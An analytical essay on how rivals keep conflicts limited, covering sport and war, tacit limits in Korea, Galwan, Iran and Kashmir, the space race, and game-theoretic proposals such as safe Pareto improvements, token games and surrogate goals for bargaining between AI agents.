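Two years before the table-tennis visit, Honduras and El Salvador went to war within weeks of playing three qualifying matches for the 1970 World Cup. Each team won its home match, and El Salvador won the decider in Mexico City. Crowds attacked visiting supporters, and newspapers in both countries reported the violence in inflammatory terms. El Salvador invaded on 14 July, and the fighting lasted about four days. JNS's *The World Cup in the shadow of war* puts the death toll at roughly 6,000, although other estimates are closer to 2,000 or 3,000.

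The quarrel between El Salvador and Honduras was about land and migration. Around 300,000 Salvadorans had settled in Honduras, many on land they did not legally own, and the Honduran government had begun to evict them under a land reform that favoured people born in Honduras. Thousands of refugees were returning to El Salvador, which had too little land for its farmers. The two countries also disagreed about where their border ran.

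Football made the public angrier and may have made the war start sooner, but three peaceful matches probably would not have stopped the evictions. El Salvador had won the decisive match before it invaded, so the war was not revenge for a defeat. The International Court of Justice ruled on the border dispute in 1992.

The Chinese and American governments wanted better relations in 1971 and used sport to show it. In 1969 the Salvadoran and Honduran governments were each under pressure at home to stand up to the other, and their football matches made backing down more embarrassing.

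### From the Asia Cup to the 2026 World Cup

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after the killings at Pahalgam in Kashmir. In August, India's sports ministry ruled out bilateral matches with Pakistan but allowed Indian teams to play Pakistan in international tournaments. Their men's cricket teams played each other three times at the Asia Cup in September.

India won every match. Its players refused to shake hands with the Pakistanis, and after the final they would not accept the trophy from Mohsin Naqvi, who was both head of the Asian Cricket Council and Pakistan's interior minister. Prime Minister Narendra Modi compared the victory to India's military operation in May. The following February, Pakistan announced a boycott of its match against India at the T20 World Cup, then reversed the decision. Both governments used cricket to express the dispute, but playing the matches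 maintained one form of contact when most others had stopped.

The Olympic Truce is much more limited than a peace settlement. In ancient Greece it mainly protected the games and the people travelling to them, and it did not stop wars elsewhere. According to Thucydides, the organisers fined Sparta in 420 BC for sending soldiers into a nearby town during the truce. Sparta argued that nobody had announced the truce there yet and refused to pay, so the organisers barred it from the games, in which the Spartans wanted to take part.

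The modern Olympic truce is a request from the United Nations General Assembly, with no penalty for breaking it. For the 2026 Winter Games in Italy, it ran from 30 January, a week before the Olympics, to 22 March, a week after the Paralympics. Russia's war in Ukraine continued throughout. On 28 February, between the Olympics and the Paralympics, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran (SuperSport, *Iran's World Cup team arrives in Mexico as US visa row rages*, 2026). Russia had also invaded Ukraine between the two events in 2022.

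When the United States, Mexico and Canada hosted the World Cup in June, an April ceasefire had largely halted the fighting with Iran. According to SBS (2026), no host had previously received a team from a country it was at war with. Iran moved its training base from Arizona to Tijuana, Mexico. American officials let the players in for their matches but required them to leave the same evening. They also refused visas to some of the staff. One official, quoted in Fox Sports' *US official says Iran knew team would have to leave the country*, explained that nobody with direct ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard would be admitted. Iran went out in the group stage, and the players flew home with the conflict unresolved (Newsday, 2026).

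The American and Iranian teams did not meet at the 2026 World Cup, which is normal for adversaries. Cha and Lim counted the possible pairings at every World Cup since 1930 and found that pairs of countries in active conflict with each other never made up more than 1.1% of the total. In 2026 there were four such pairs out of 1,128. Countries in active conflict have played each other only four times. Before the 1998 match between Iran and the United States, the Iranians gave their opponents white roses and the teams posed for a photograph together, but relations between the governments remained hostile. Organisers also keep some enemies apart by banning them, as they did with Russia in 2026.

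### Has a match ever settled a dispute?

No modern case here shows a match settling a dispute between governments. Table tennis helped open talks that both sides already wanted, and the mixed teams in Iraq changed how some players treated one another. In neither case had anyone promised to give something up if they lost. Results like these are therefore little evidence of what would happen if two rivals agreed to play for something they were fighting over.

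Some Native American peoples in what is now the south-eastern United States reportedly played for land in a ball game related to lacrosse. Cherokee tradition holds that they won a large tract in northern Georgia from the Creeks this way, and the town of Ball Ground takes its name from the story. Another account describes a game between the Creeks and the Choctaws in about 1790 for the rights to a beaver pond. The Creeks won, the two sides quarrelled, and hundreds of people died in the battle that followed. Both stories come from traditions written down long afterwards, so they are no better evidence than Livy's account of the Horatii.

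## Limited clashes between armed states: diplomatic and military case studies

Governments at war have often left their worst weapons unused, or spared an enemy's bases just across a border, without a signed agreement. These wars were bounded contests, but unlike national teams at a World Cup, the governments were fighting over land or power that one of them might have to give up.

### Lines that both sides can see

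In the Second World War, Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities but did not use poison gas against each other. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) explains this partly by the simplicity of the rule. Enemies who cannot negotiate have to guess which limits the other side will accept. A complete ban on gas avoided the questions a partial ban would have raised about how much could be used, where and against whom. The European powers had signed a treaty against gas in 1925, but Schelling thinks it only gave them a rule they could choose to keep.

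Fear of retaliation in kind was probably just as important. Japan used gas repeatedly in China, whose army had little means to respond, but held back from using it against the Americans.

Schelling applies the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. If a government may use ten, nobody can explain why it should not use eleven. If it destroys one uniquely valuable bridge, it will soon find a second target that seems almost as valuable. *The Strategy of Conflict* makes a similar point about retreats. An army that falls back to a river can expect its enemy to believe it will make a stand there. If it retreats further, it has no obvious place left to stop, so the enemy will expect it to keep going.

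Mistakes in judging the size of attacks also weaken limits on the degree of force. If each side means to match the other's last attack exactly but overestimates it by 10%, the tenth reply will be about 2.6 times as large as the original attack (1.1^10), although neither side has tried to escalate.

Schelling distinguishes between crossing a line to punish the enemy for a breach and crossing it to avoid defeat. A clear line makes it easier to see who broke the rule, and therefore whom to punish, but it does less to restrain a government that is losing.

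### The secret air war over Korea

In the Korean War of 1950–1953, the United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb China across the Yalu River, and American commanders had orders to bomb only the Korean ends of the Yalu bridges. The communist side did not attack American bases in Japan or the crowded port of Pusan in South Korea. These limits protected China, Japan and the Soviet Union far better than Korea. Within them, both sides fought as hard as they could, and more than two million people died, most of them Korean.

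The 38th parallel, the old border between the two Koreas, was a conspicuous line, but it twice failed to stop armies in 1950. North Korea crossed it in June, and American troops crossed it in the other direction in October. China had warned through the Indian ambassador in Beijing that it would intervene if American troops crossed, but American officials thought China was bluffing. Schelling concludes that China entered the war mainly to keep the Americans from conquering all of Korea, not to punish them for breaking a rule.

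From November 1950, Soviet fighter pilots based in Manchuria fought American pilots over North Korea. They flew aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings and had orders to stay away from the sea and the front line, where the Americans might capture them. The Americans soon heard Russian on the radio, but their government kept the Soviet role secret until it declassified the evidence about half a century later. Lawfare's review of *Secret Wars*, by the political scientist Austin Carson, describes this secrecy as a puzzle.

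In his book and an earlier article, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), Carson explains this as a way of controlling escalation. If the air battles had become public, voters and allies would have demanded a response, and either government would have looked weak for holding back. While the battles stayed secret, leaders on both sides could continue the fighting at the same level or stop it without visibly giving in. According to a summary of the argument in Small Wars Journal (2020), a government that intervenes covertly also shows its rival that its aims are limited.

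American officials may have had other reasons for silence, such as hiding how well they could listen to Soviet radio, and Carson accepts that his theory does not fit every limited war or covert intervention. In 1966, Schelling doubted that popular belief could make it true that combat between Soviet and American troops would inevitably lead to general war. He was right, since Soviet and American pilots had already fought each other for more than two years without starting one. But the case changes how his argument should be read, because it suggests that while leaders need to be able to see a limit, they may find it easier to keep if the public cannot see everything that happens near it.

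### Fists and stones in the Himalayas

India and China fought a war over their border in 1962 and still disagree about where it runs. Their armies face each other across what both call the Line of Actual Control, which stretches some 3,500 kilometres through mountains. Each army patrols up to where it believes the line runs, so their patrols sometimes meet on ground that both claim.

In 1996 India and China agreed not to open fire, set off blasts or hunt with guns or explosives within two kilometres of the Line of Actual Control. Hunting was presumably included because a distant shot might be mistaken for an attack. The rule suited a border whose location was disputed, because soldiers could hear a gunshot even when they disagreed about who was trespassing.

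For many years, Indian and Chinese troops on the Himalayan border mostly shouted, shoved and threw stones when they clashed. Their restraint resembled that of the street gangs Schelling described in 1966, which "agree" to fight with fists and stones but not with knives or guns. After 1975, no soldier died there in a clash between the two armies until 2020.

On the night of 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought for hours in the Galwan valley in Ladakh with rocks, iron rods and nail-studded clubs. Some men fell into a freezing river. Each government accused the other's troops of crossing the Line of Actual Control and starting the fight. Liu's *Why are Indian and Chinese soldiers fighting* reports that 20 Indian soldiers died and 76 were injured. China acknowledged four deaths eight months later, and the real number may be higher.

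The Indian soldiers were carrying firearms, and their government cited the 1996 agreement and a later one from 2005 to explain why they had not used them. Firstpost's *Galwan Valley face-off* points out that the 1996 agreement also forbids either side to use its military capability against the other. The soldiers therefore followed the rule about guns but broke the broader rule against attacking each other.

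Within days, India reportedly allowed its commanders to authorise gunfire in extraordinary circumstances. India also banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps, and both countries sent tens of thousands of extra troops to the mountains. In late August 2020, Indian soldiers occupied heights south of Pangong Lake. Shots fired near the lake in September were the first on the border in 45 years. Each army blamed the other, and nobody was hurt. The heights gave India something to trade, and the two armies withdrew from the lakeside in February 2021. In several places they set up buffer zones where neither would patrol. Their soldiers brawled again in December 2022, in the eastern state of Arunachal Pradesh, but nobody died.

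An agreement in October 2024 restored patrols and grazing at Depsang and Demchok, the last two disputed places in the Ladakh standoff. India's defence ministry reports that China significantly reduced its forces near the border in 2025 (Pasricha, 2026, *India says China has scaled back troop numbers along their border*). The ministry gave no figures for India's troops, and both countries are still building roads that would bring soldiers back quickly. In September 2026, President Xi Jinping visited India for the first time in seven years.

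Tensions have since shifted east to Arunachal Pradesh. The Pioneer's *India-China Boundary Talks* (2026) describes reports that patrols met near Taksing in late July 2026 and that Chinese soldiers came back and pitched tents, though Indian defence officials called this unverified. Generals began talks in early September. A source told Bhattacharjya (2026), in *India-China Military Talks Focus On Arunachal Tensions*, that "de-escalation was visible". Jacob's *India says Chinese deviation from established patrolling patterns disturbs LAC situation* (2026) reports that in October the head of India's border police spoke of a continuing face-off there, and that the foreign ministry responded that disturbances happen when Chinese troops depart from their usual patrols. Hindustan Times' *India-China military commanders' talks focus on border management, outstanding issues along LAC* (2026) reported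 a second round of talks in late November. Separate talks, now in their 25th round since 2003, have not moved the boundary.

The rule against firearms probably helped keep soldiers from shooting at Galwan. Both governments wanted to avoid a war, but the frightened soldiers fighting in the dark had no time to consult them, and they still held their fire while their comrades were dying. They may also have feared hitting their own side.

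The same rule may have made brawls more likely. An article in War on the Rocks on missile strikes contrasts the game of chicken, where both drivers know they could die, with bumper cars, where at least one driver may test the limits because neither expects much damage. Soldiers who are sure that nobody will shoot have less reason to avoid a shoving match. The rule named guns and explosives, so soldiers were still free to make better clubs.

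### Missiles sent with a warning

In January 2020 the United States killed Qasem Soleimani, one of Iran's most important generals. Iran responded by firing sixteen missiles at American targets at al-Asad air base in Iraq. The Washington Institute reports that Iran gave the Iraqi government notice, probably expecting it to tell the Americans, who evacuated or took shelter. About 100 suffered concussions, but none died. The warning did not protect bystanders, however. The same night, Iranian air defences waiting for American retaliation mistakenly shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board.

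Iran did something similar after American aircraft bombed three of its nuclear sites on 22 June 2025. The next day it warned the United States and then fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American-run air base in Qatar. Iran said it had chosen a base away from populated areas and had fired as many missiles as the Americans had dropped bombs. According to Al-Monitor's *Trump announces Iran-Israel ceasefire as IRGC targets Qatar's Al-Udeid* (2025), the Americans had dropped 14 large bombs and launched over two dozen cruise missiles, which Iran apparently did not count. President Trump counted 14 Iranian missiles, but a Qatari general counted 19, according to MPR News' *Iran launches missile attack on US base in Qatar* (2025). Qatar said it had intercepted all but one.

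The exact number hardly mattered because nobody had been hurt. Iran's leaders could tell their people that they had responded in equal measure, and Trump had no dead soldiers to avenge. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he called the attack "a very weak response" and thanked Iran for "early notice". He announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel the same day. Iran's warning made stopping easier, but both governments seem to have wanted to stop already.

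The calm between Iran and the United States lasted eight months, but the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme remained. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader. *How Would Iran Respond to a U.S. Attack?*, published before the war by CSIS, a Washington research institute, gave reasons from history and theory to expect near-term limits on a larger conflict. Instead, Iran hit nine countries in less than 24 hours, and its early targets again included Al Udeid. It then attacked airports, hotels and energy plants and began to mine the Strait of Hormuz.

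Analysts explain the change differently. The Stimson Center's *Iran Isn't Flailing, It's Executing a Coercive Risk Strategy* argues that Iran had also warned of its attack on Israel in April 2024, and that the strikes that followed taught it that restraint does not deter an enemy who fails to return it. A second CSIS analysis, *Iran's War Strategy*, also describes Iran as having learned from the earlier clashes, but stresses that the government was now fighting for its survival. That would fit the evidence from fig wasps and honeybee queens, which fight to the death when they have little future to protect. Both explanations may be right, but neither rests on records of discussions among Iran's leaders.

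Some restraint returned during the war. A deal signed in June had collapsed within weeks, but in late July Iran said it had stopped attacking American allies because the Americans had not bombed it for two nights (Al-Monitor's *Iran says halts Middle East attacks as US holds fire* (2026)). Reports at the time also said the United States was worried about running short of munitions. ABC News' *Iran says war with US remains volatile* (2026) reported that by 5 December the two countries were trading strikes less often, but the war had no end in sight. Iran's foreign minister insisted that Iran aimed only at American bases, not at its neighbours, then added that "sometimes maybe one rocket goes out of hand".

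### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India also tried to announce a limit when it attacked Pakistan on 7 May 2025, two weeks after the killings at Pahalgam in Kashmir. It said it had struck nine militant camps, had avoided Pakistan's armed forces and did not want to escalate. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft, though the two governments dispute how many. An Indian defence attaché later said the losses happened because political leaders had forbidden pilots to attack Pakistani military sites and air defences.

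India then dropped the restriction. By 10 May each side was striking the other's air bases, and they agreed to a ceasefire that day. India had been losing aircraft because of a limit it had chosen alone, and Pakistan had never accepted that an attack on its territory was limited. Some other limits held, as neither army invaded and pilots on both sides apparently fired from their own airspace.

These limits have loosened from one crisis to the next. In 1999 India forbade its air force to cross the line that divides Kashmir. In 2016 it announced that ground troops had raided across that line, and in 2019 its aircraft bombed a target in undisputed Pakistani territory. In 2025 it hit Pakistan's most populous province and then air bases around the country. Each crisis that ended without a major war may have persuaded leaders that they could safely go a little further next time. On the Chinese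 border, by contrast, a written rule that applied equally to both armies lasted 24 years before India loosened it.

### The race to the Moon

The United States and the Soviet Union also competed for status without fighting, through a space race. They never agreed on rules or a finishing line. The Soviets launched the first satellite in 1957 and sent the first man into space in April 1961. President Kennedy then asked his advisers to find a space contest that the United States could win. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun recommended landing people on the Moon, which would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had, so their lead would count for little. American astronauts landed in July 1969.

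The loser of the race to the Moon had nothing to hand over. In 1967, while either side could still have won, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that bars any country from claiming the Moon and bans nuclear weapons from orbit. The Soviet Union also denied that it had been racing. Its Moon rocket failed on all four launches, and the government kept the project secret until the late 1980s. A country will find defeat easy to bear if it can pretend it never took part, but a contest that allows this cannot settle a dispute.

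There is little sign that the space race displaced military competition. American spending on space peaked in 1966 at about 4% of the federal budget, when defence received roughly ten times as much. The American nuclear stockpile peaked the next year at more than 31,000 warheads. The Cuban missile crisis and much of the Vietnam War also took place during the race. The Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever built only six months after sending the first man into space, although the two governments might have looked for prestige in more dangerous ways without the race.

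In its early years, the space race was close to a weapons display. The rocket that launched the first satellite was an intercontinental missile, and the first American to orbit the Earth rode on a modified one. A successful launch therefore gave the other side reliable evidence of its rival's strength, much as a stag's roar does. By 1969 the overlap was smaller. The American Moon rocket was far too large and slow to prepare to be a useful weapon, though the programme helped to pay for early microchips, which missiles also used.

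Spy satellites probably did more for peace than the Moon landing. They belonged to a separate, secret programme, and from 1960 their photographs helped show American leaders that the Soviets had far fewer long-range missiles than feared. Later, each government could check from orbit whether the other was keeping to arms treaties.

### Did nuclear weapons do the work?

A sceptic could say that the lines made no difference, because fear of nuclear war would have restrained the governments involved whatever rules they had. The Soviet Union and the United States both had nuclear weapons when their pilots fought over Korea, as did India and China when they clashed at Galwan, and India and Pakistan when they fought in May 2025.

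The bargaining model supports part of this objection. Suppose two equal rivals are fighting over a prize and an unrestricted war would destroy nine tenths of it. Each expects only 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 of the prize from war, so each would rather accept any division that leaves it more than 5%. Nearly every way of stopping is then better than fighting on, but the rivals can't work out from this calculation where to stop. A general who would accept the river, the old border or the next ridge still has to guess which one the enemy has in mind.

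Schelling would accept much of the objection too, since he thought that only the threat of reprisal or of a wider breakdown could enforce a tacit limit. But the threat need not be nuclear. Britain and Germany refrained from using gas against each other in the Second World War before anyone had a nuclear bomb, and Iran had no nuclear bomb when it warned the Americans of its strike on Al Udeid.

India's borders with Pakistan and China offer a better comparison. In the late 2010s, by India's count, Pakistani troops broke the ceasefire in Kashmir thousands of times a year, mostly by firing across the line. Indian and Chinese soldiers did not fire at each other in those years. Nuclear weapons cannot explain the difference, because all three countries have been openly nuclear-armed since 1998. The firearms rule might explain it, but so might the insurgency in Kashmir and the emptiness of much of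 the Chinese border.

Nuclear weapons may encourage small clashes, because leaders confident that nobody wants a nuclear war may think a limited attack is safe. In 1999, Pakistan sent soldiers across the Line of Control in Kashmir, a year after it and India had tested nuclear weapons. Deterrence may therefore help explain why such clashes happen as well as why they stay small.

### Few cases and closed archives

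Five well-known cases in which nuclear-armed states fought each other directly are the air war over Korea, the Soviet-Chinese border fighting of 1969, the 1999 war in Kashmir, the 2020 clash between India and China at Galwan, and the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. None became a general war. If each had had a 45% chance of becoming one, all five would still have stayed limited about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so five limited outcomes cannot rule out that such fighting is very dangerous. The cases also differ so much that pooling them is questionable.

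Secrecy makes the list unreliable. A scholar who compiled it in 1980 would probably have left out Korea and might have concluded that Soviet and American forces had never fought each other. Other clashes may still be missing because hiding them suited both governments. Evidence about motives is thin even for a famous clash. China has not published the orders its soldiers had at Galwan, so outsiders cannot tell whether they held their fire because of the 1996 agreement, because an officer told them to, or because they could not see in the dark whom they would hit.

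## Formal proposals for AI agents: mock conflict with binding results

A government can order its soldiers not to shoot, but it seldom shows the order to its rival and can change the order the next day. The kings and cities that sent champions had a similar problem. They could swear oaths and exchange hostages, but neither side could check whether the other meant to accept defeat.

Software agents might do better, because one program can read another's instructions before they deal with each other. An AI agent might also hand its negotiations to a successor that has to follow those instructions, so the agent could not back out after a loss.

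Theorists study this possibility with *program games*, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Suppose two players would both gain from cooperating, but each would gain more by cheating. A program could cooperate if the other program is identical to it, and cheat otherwise. When both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, credit a version of this program to McAfee.

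The same abilities can make conflict more likely. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that transparency may make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more tempting. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. A promise to back down if the demands clash might not help, since a rival that knew of the promise could safely demand more. DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London group that studies conflict between AI systems. Its researchers accept that bargaining will sometimes fail and propose ways to make the failure less destructive.

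### A change that leaves nobody worse off

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the basic idea. Two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission of experts. A commission can send an army to demand the desert, or use the army only to defend its own borders. If both demand the desert, they fight a war that leaves each country with −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. A commission could also choose to have no army, but it never would, because an armed neighbour could then invade.

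The parliaments do not know what their commissions will decide. They could agree on a fixed result, such as 1 point each, but a country that would have won the desert would be worse off.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the parliaments forbid both commissions to raise an army. Each commission can then either send its country's leader alone to demand the desert or send no one. The parliaments also tell the commissions to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as the war would have been, perhaps by paying the commissioners accordingly. The commissioners then face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, there is no war, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. The other outcomes keep their old values. Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the matching one.

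A *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) is a change of this kind, which leaves every player at least as well off however their representatives would have played. The argument requires no probabilities, but it assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way.

In one equilibrium of the original game, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in sixteen. Replacing that war with a harmless clash would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

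DiGiovanni's agenda applies the idea to war under the name *simulated conflict*. The agents bargain as they otherwise would, and if talks fail, they honour the result of a simulated war. For disputed territory, DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest using the costless lottery from the bargaining models, but only if talks break down.

Rivals can settle a dispute by simulated war without agreeing on what would be fair, which arbitration would require. Each side makes the same demands it would have made without the simulation, and a side that could have frightened its neighbour into giving up most of the land can still do so. The proposal therefore doesn't make the outcome fairer, but it gives the side making threats as much reason to sign as the side being threatened.

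### The Seaway Dispute

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) works out an example in which the players do not need representatives. Melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each country can claim either just the disputed part or the full seaway, which includes some of the other's waters. It can make its claim by sending its navy or by announcing it. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the country on the left.

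| | Full, announced | Full, navy | Part, announced | Part, navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, announced | 2, 2 | −1, 8 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| Full, navy | 8, −1 | −50, −50 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| Part, announced | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| Part, navy | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Announcing a claim to the disputed part is better than either full claim, whatever the other country does, so the countries should end up in the four cells at the bottom right. In those cells, they share the disputed part if both make announcements and fight if both send their navies. If only one sends its navy, that country wins.

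Suppose each country expects to win and get 5. They cannot agree on any single result or lottery between results, because the payoffs in each cell total at most 7, so no agreement can give both countries more than 3.5.

They can still agree to play a *token game*. Each country writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and both turn their papers over at the same time. The countries have promised to carry out a particular lottery for each combination of words, and the words have no other effect.

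| The papers | Default payoffs | Token payoffs | What the countries then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "announce" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 20%: both announce claims to the disputed part. 40%: both claim the full seaway, the first by navy and the second by announcement. 40%: the same with the roles reversed |
| First "navy", second "announce" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | Both claim the full seaway. The first sends its navy two thirds of the time, the second one third, and the other country makes an announcement |
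| First "announce", second "navy" | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | The same, with the chances reversed |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | 50%: both announce claims to the disputed part. 50%: both send their navies there and fight |

The lotteries do produce these payoffs. When only the first country writes "navy", it gets (2/3) × 8 + (1/3) × (−1) = 5, and the second gets (2/3) × (−1) + (1/3) × 8 = 2. When both write "announce", each gets 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.4 × (−1) = 3.2. When both write "navy", each gets 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.

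Every token payoff follows the rule 0.6*v* + 2, where *v* is the default payoff. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number and adding a constant does not change which choice the player prefers, so a country that would have sent its navy should write "navy". The token payoff is at least as large as *v* whenever *v* is 5 or less. Since 5 is the most either country could have got by default, neither can do worse than it would have by default.

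The first version of *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gave −5.5 where the rule gives −4. A lottery with a 5/8 chance of war does produce −5.5, which is still better than −10, but the mistake matters because it gives the two games different structures. In the equilibrium where both countries choose at random, each sends its navy 23% of the time in the default game and writes "navy" 23% of the time in the correct token game. With −5.5, the token-game figure falls to 19%, so there is no longer a good reason to expect the countries to play both games alike. The March 2026 version gives −4. It also corrects a claim that sending the navy to the disputed part is always strictly better than sending it to claim everything, since the two choices are equally bad if the other country sends its navy to the disputed part.

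"No worse" means no worse on average, before the lottery takes place. A country that would have won 5 for certain now has a one-in-three chance of getting −1.

The token game also does not abolish war. If both countries write "navy", they have to fight half the time, even though both would rather call it off. If they always called it off, each would get 2, and writing "navy" would never be worse than writing "announce". Both would then write "navy", and the token game would no longer resemble the original dispute. The mediator who had to walk away from some preventable wars faced the same problem.

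### Paying an outsider instead of fighting

Money can replace real conflict. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe a game of chicken in which two reckless players crash and get −9 each. If only one is reckless, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Two cautious players get 3 each. The combined payoff is −18 in a crash and 6 in every other case.

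The players promise never to crash. If both would have been reckless, they play safely instead and each pay 12 to an outsider, which lowers each player's payoff from 3 to −9. Before the game, they sell the right to receive this combined payment of 24. A buyer who expects each player to be reckless one time in six should pay up to 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67, which the players split. At that price, each player is about 0.33 better off whatever happens, and their incentives are unchanged. The buyer must not be able to influence the players, and the players should not learn the price until after the game, since they could infer something about each other from it.

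Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested how often each arrangement would help in 350,000 games with random payoffs and three to nine options per player. Plain token games offered an improvement in 9% of the games. Token games with payments between the players did so in 46%, but in most of those only one player could gain. The other would lose nothing by agreeing, though a country might well refuse to do its rival a favour. Real disputes do not have random payoffs, so these figures are better for comparing the methods than for predicting how many wars they could replace.

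### Surrogate goals

Other proposals deal with threats. A *surrogate goal* is a harmless extra goal that an agent adopts so that threats will target it instead of what the agent's owner values. Suppose a blackmailer plans to poison a city's water unless the AI managing the supply pays a ransom. The city could build the AI to care about a meaningless computer file too, and to give in to threats against the file exactly as often as to threats against the water. If deleting the file is slightly easier than poisoning the water, the blackmailer should threaten the file. If the AI then refuses to pay and the blackmailer carries out the threat, the city loses only the file.

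According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* compares the extra goal to a honeypot, a decoy that security engineers set up to attract hackers.

DiGiovanni notes that for this to work, an agent only has to respond to threats against the surrogate as it would to equally credible threats against its original goals, without changing its values broadly. But the blackmailer has no reason to switch unless the surrogate is a slightly better target, and making it one involves some loss for the agent. The bargaining model in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) can be used to estimate that loss. It assumes that the two sides choose the ransom that maximises the product of their gains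 from avoiding the threatened act. For a fully credible threat, that ransom is half the difference between what the victim and the blackmailer would each lose if the threat were carried out.

If poisoning the water would do 10 units of harm and cost the blackmailer 4, the ransom is 3. If deleting the file costs the blackmailer only 3, the ransom rises to 3.5. The city pays 0.5 more whenever it gives in but avoids 10 units of harm whenever the blackmailer carries out the threat. The surrogate goal is therefore worthwhile if blackmailers carry out more than about 5% of their threats.

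The city can set the difference this precisely only if it knows the blackmailer's costs. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists the lack of this information as one of two key obstacles. Without it, a cautious city would make the surrogate a much more attractive target, and so pay higher ransoms.

### Programs that renegotiate

In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. A's program demands that 50% of those values be its own, whatever happens. B's program demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so A refuses and B triggers the device, destroying everything.

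A *renegotiation program* keeps the original demand but adds a fallback. In the example, A still demands 50% and B 80%. If both have renegotiation programs and their demands clash, each proposes an outcome that is better for both, and they carry it out if the proposals match. Here, both propose to fight for control without doomsday devices. If the proposals differ, or if one side has an ordinary program, each agent acts as it would have originally.

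The fallback here is still a fight, but without one weapon, as when Britain and Germany refrained from using gas. B also has to be sure that A has not changed its demand. Suppose A would have accepted 20% out of fear of the device but now holds out for 50% because it knows the fallback is milder. B would then lose a lot by agreeing to renegotiate.

DiGiovanni and colleagues looked for conditions under which each agent would choose to renegotiate out of self-interest. In their example, two people have AI assistants schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Assistants that can renegotiate could fall back on the third slot. Each person then gets 1, the same as if their assistant had accepted the other person's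 preferred slot, so a stubborn assistant gains nothing from reaching the fallback.

Their main result generalises this example. Under certain conditions, each agent does no worse if it is willing to renegotiate to the point where it gets the lowest payoff it could receive from any efficient deal. Macé and colleagues describe this as a guarantee that each agent gets at least its least preferred trade. The guarantee cannot be raised without further assumptions.

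The value of such a guarantee depends on how bad the conflict would be. When two equal villages claimed land worth 100 and a war did 20 in damage to each, each expected 30 from fighting. A guarantee of 0, the value of giving in completely, is useless to them. If the war would instead do 80 in damage to each village, fighting would be worth −30, and the guarantee would leave each of them 30 better off. The result is most useful for preventing catastrophes that are worse than surrender, and is of little use in an ordinary war over land.

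The conditions are also demanding, and DiGiovanni and colleagues call the setting idealised. Each agent must be able to read the other's program exactly and verify how it would have responded to other programs. The agents must choose their programs independently, and none can expect a rival to punish a program just because it allows renegotiation. An agent that expects to do equally well with or without renegotiation must prefer to renegotiate. In the later agenda, DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the choices may not have to be independent, but also says that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which leaves a rival little to lose by bargaining harder.

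### Cheaper conflict and higher demands

Agents that expect a harmless conflict may demand more, just as people with good insurance may take more risks. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) make a similar point about states in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*. They describe war as a punishment for getting into a dispute, so institutions that make war less likely also weaken that punishment and may encourage states to arm.

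Once a clash of demands no longer harms Aliceland, demanding the desert gives it 1 point more than staying at home, whatever Bobbesia does. Its parliament would therefore want to appoint a commission that always makes demands. If it does, Bobbesia gets only 1 point in cases where it would have won the desert and received 2 under the old arrangement. The change is then no longer safe for Bobbesia, even though the countries still avoid a war.

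Oesterheld and Conitzer's commissioners have no reason to become more aggressive themselves, because a clash is still as bad for them as before. But a parliament could still choose aggressive commissioners. Kovařík, whom DiGiovanni cites on this point, calls the usual framing unrealistic for essentially this reason. The theory compares two ways of playing the same game, while real players would know about the safer version years in advance and could prepare for it. Oesterheld accepts that it would be a problem if people trained their AI systems differently because they expected to use surrogate goals later.

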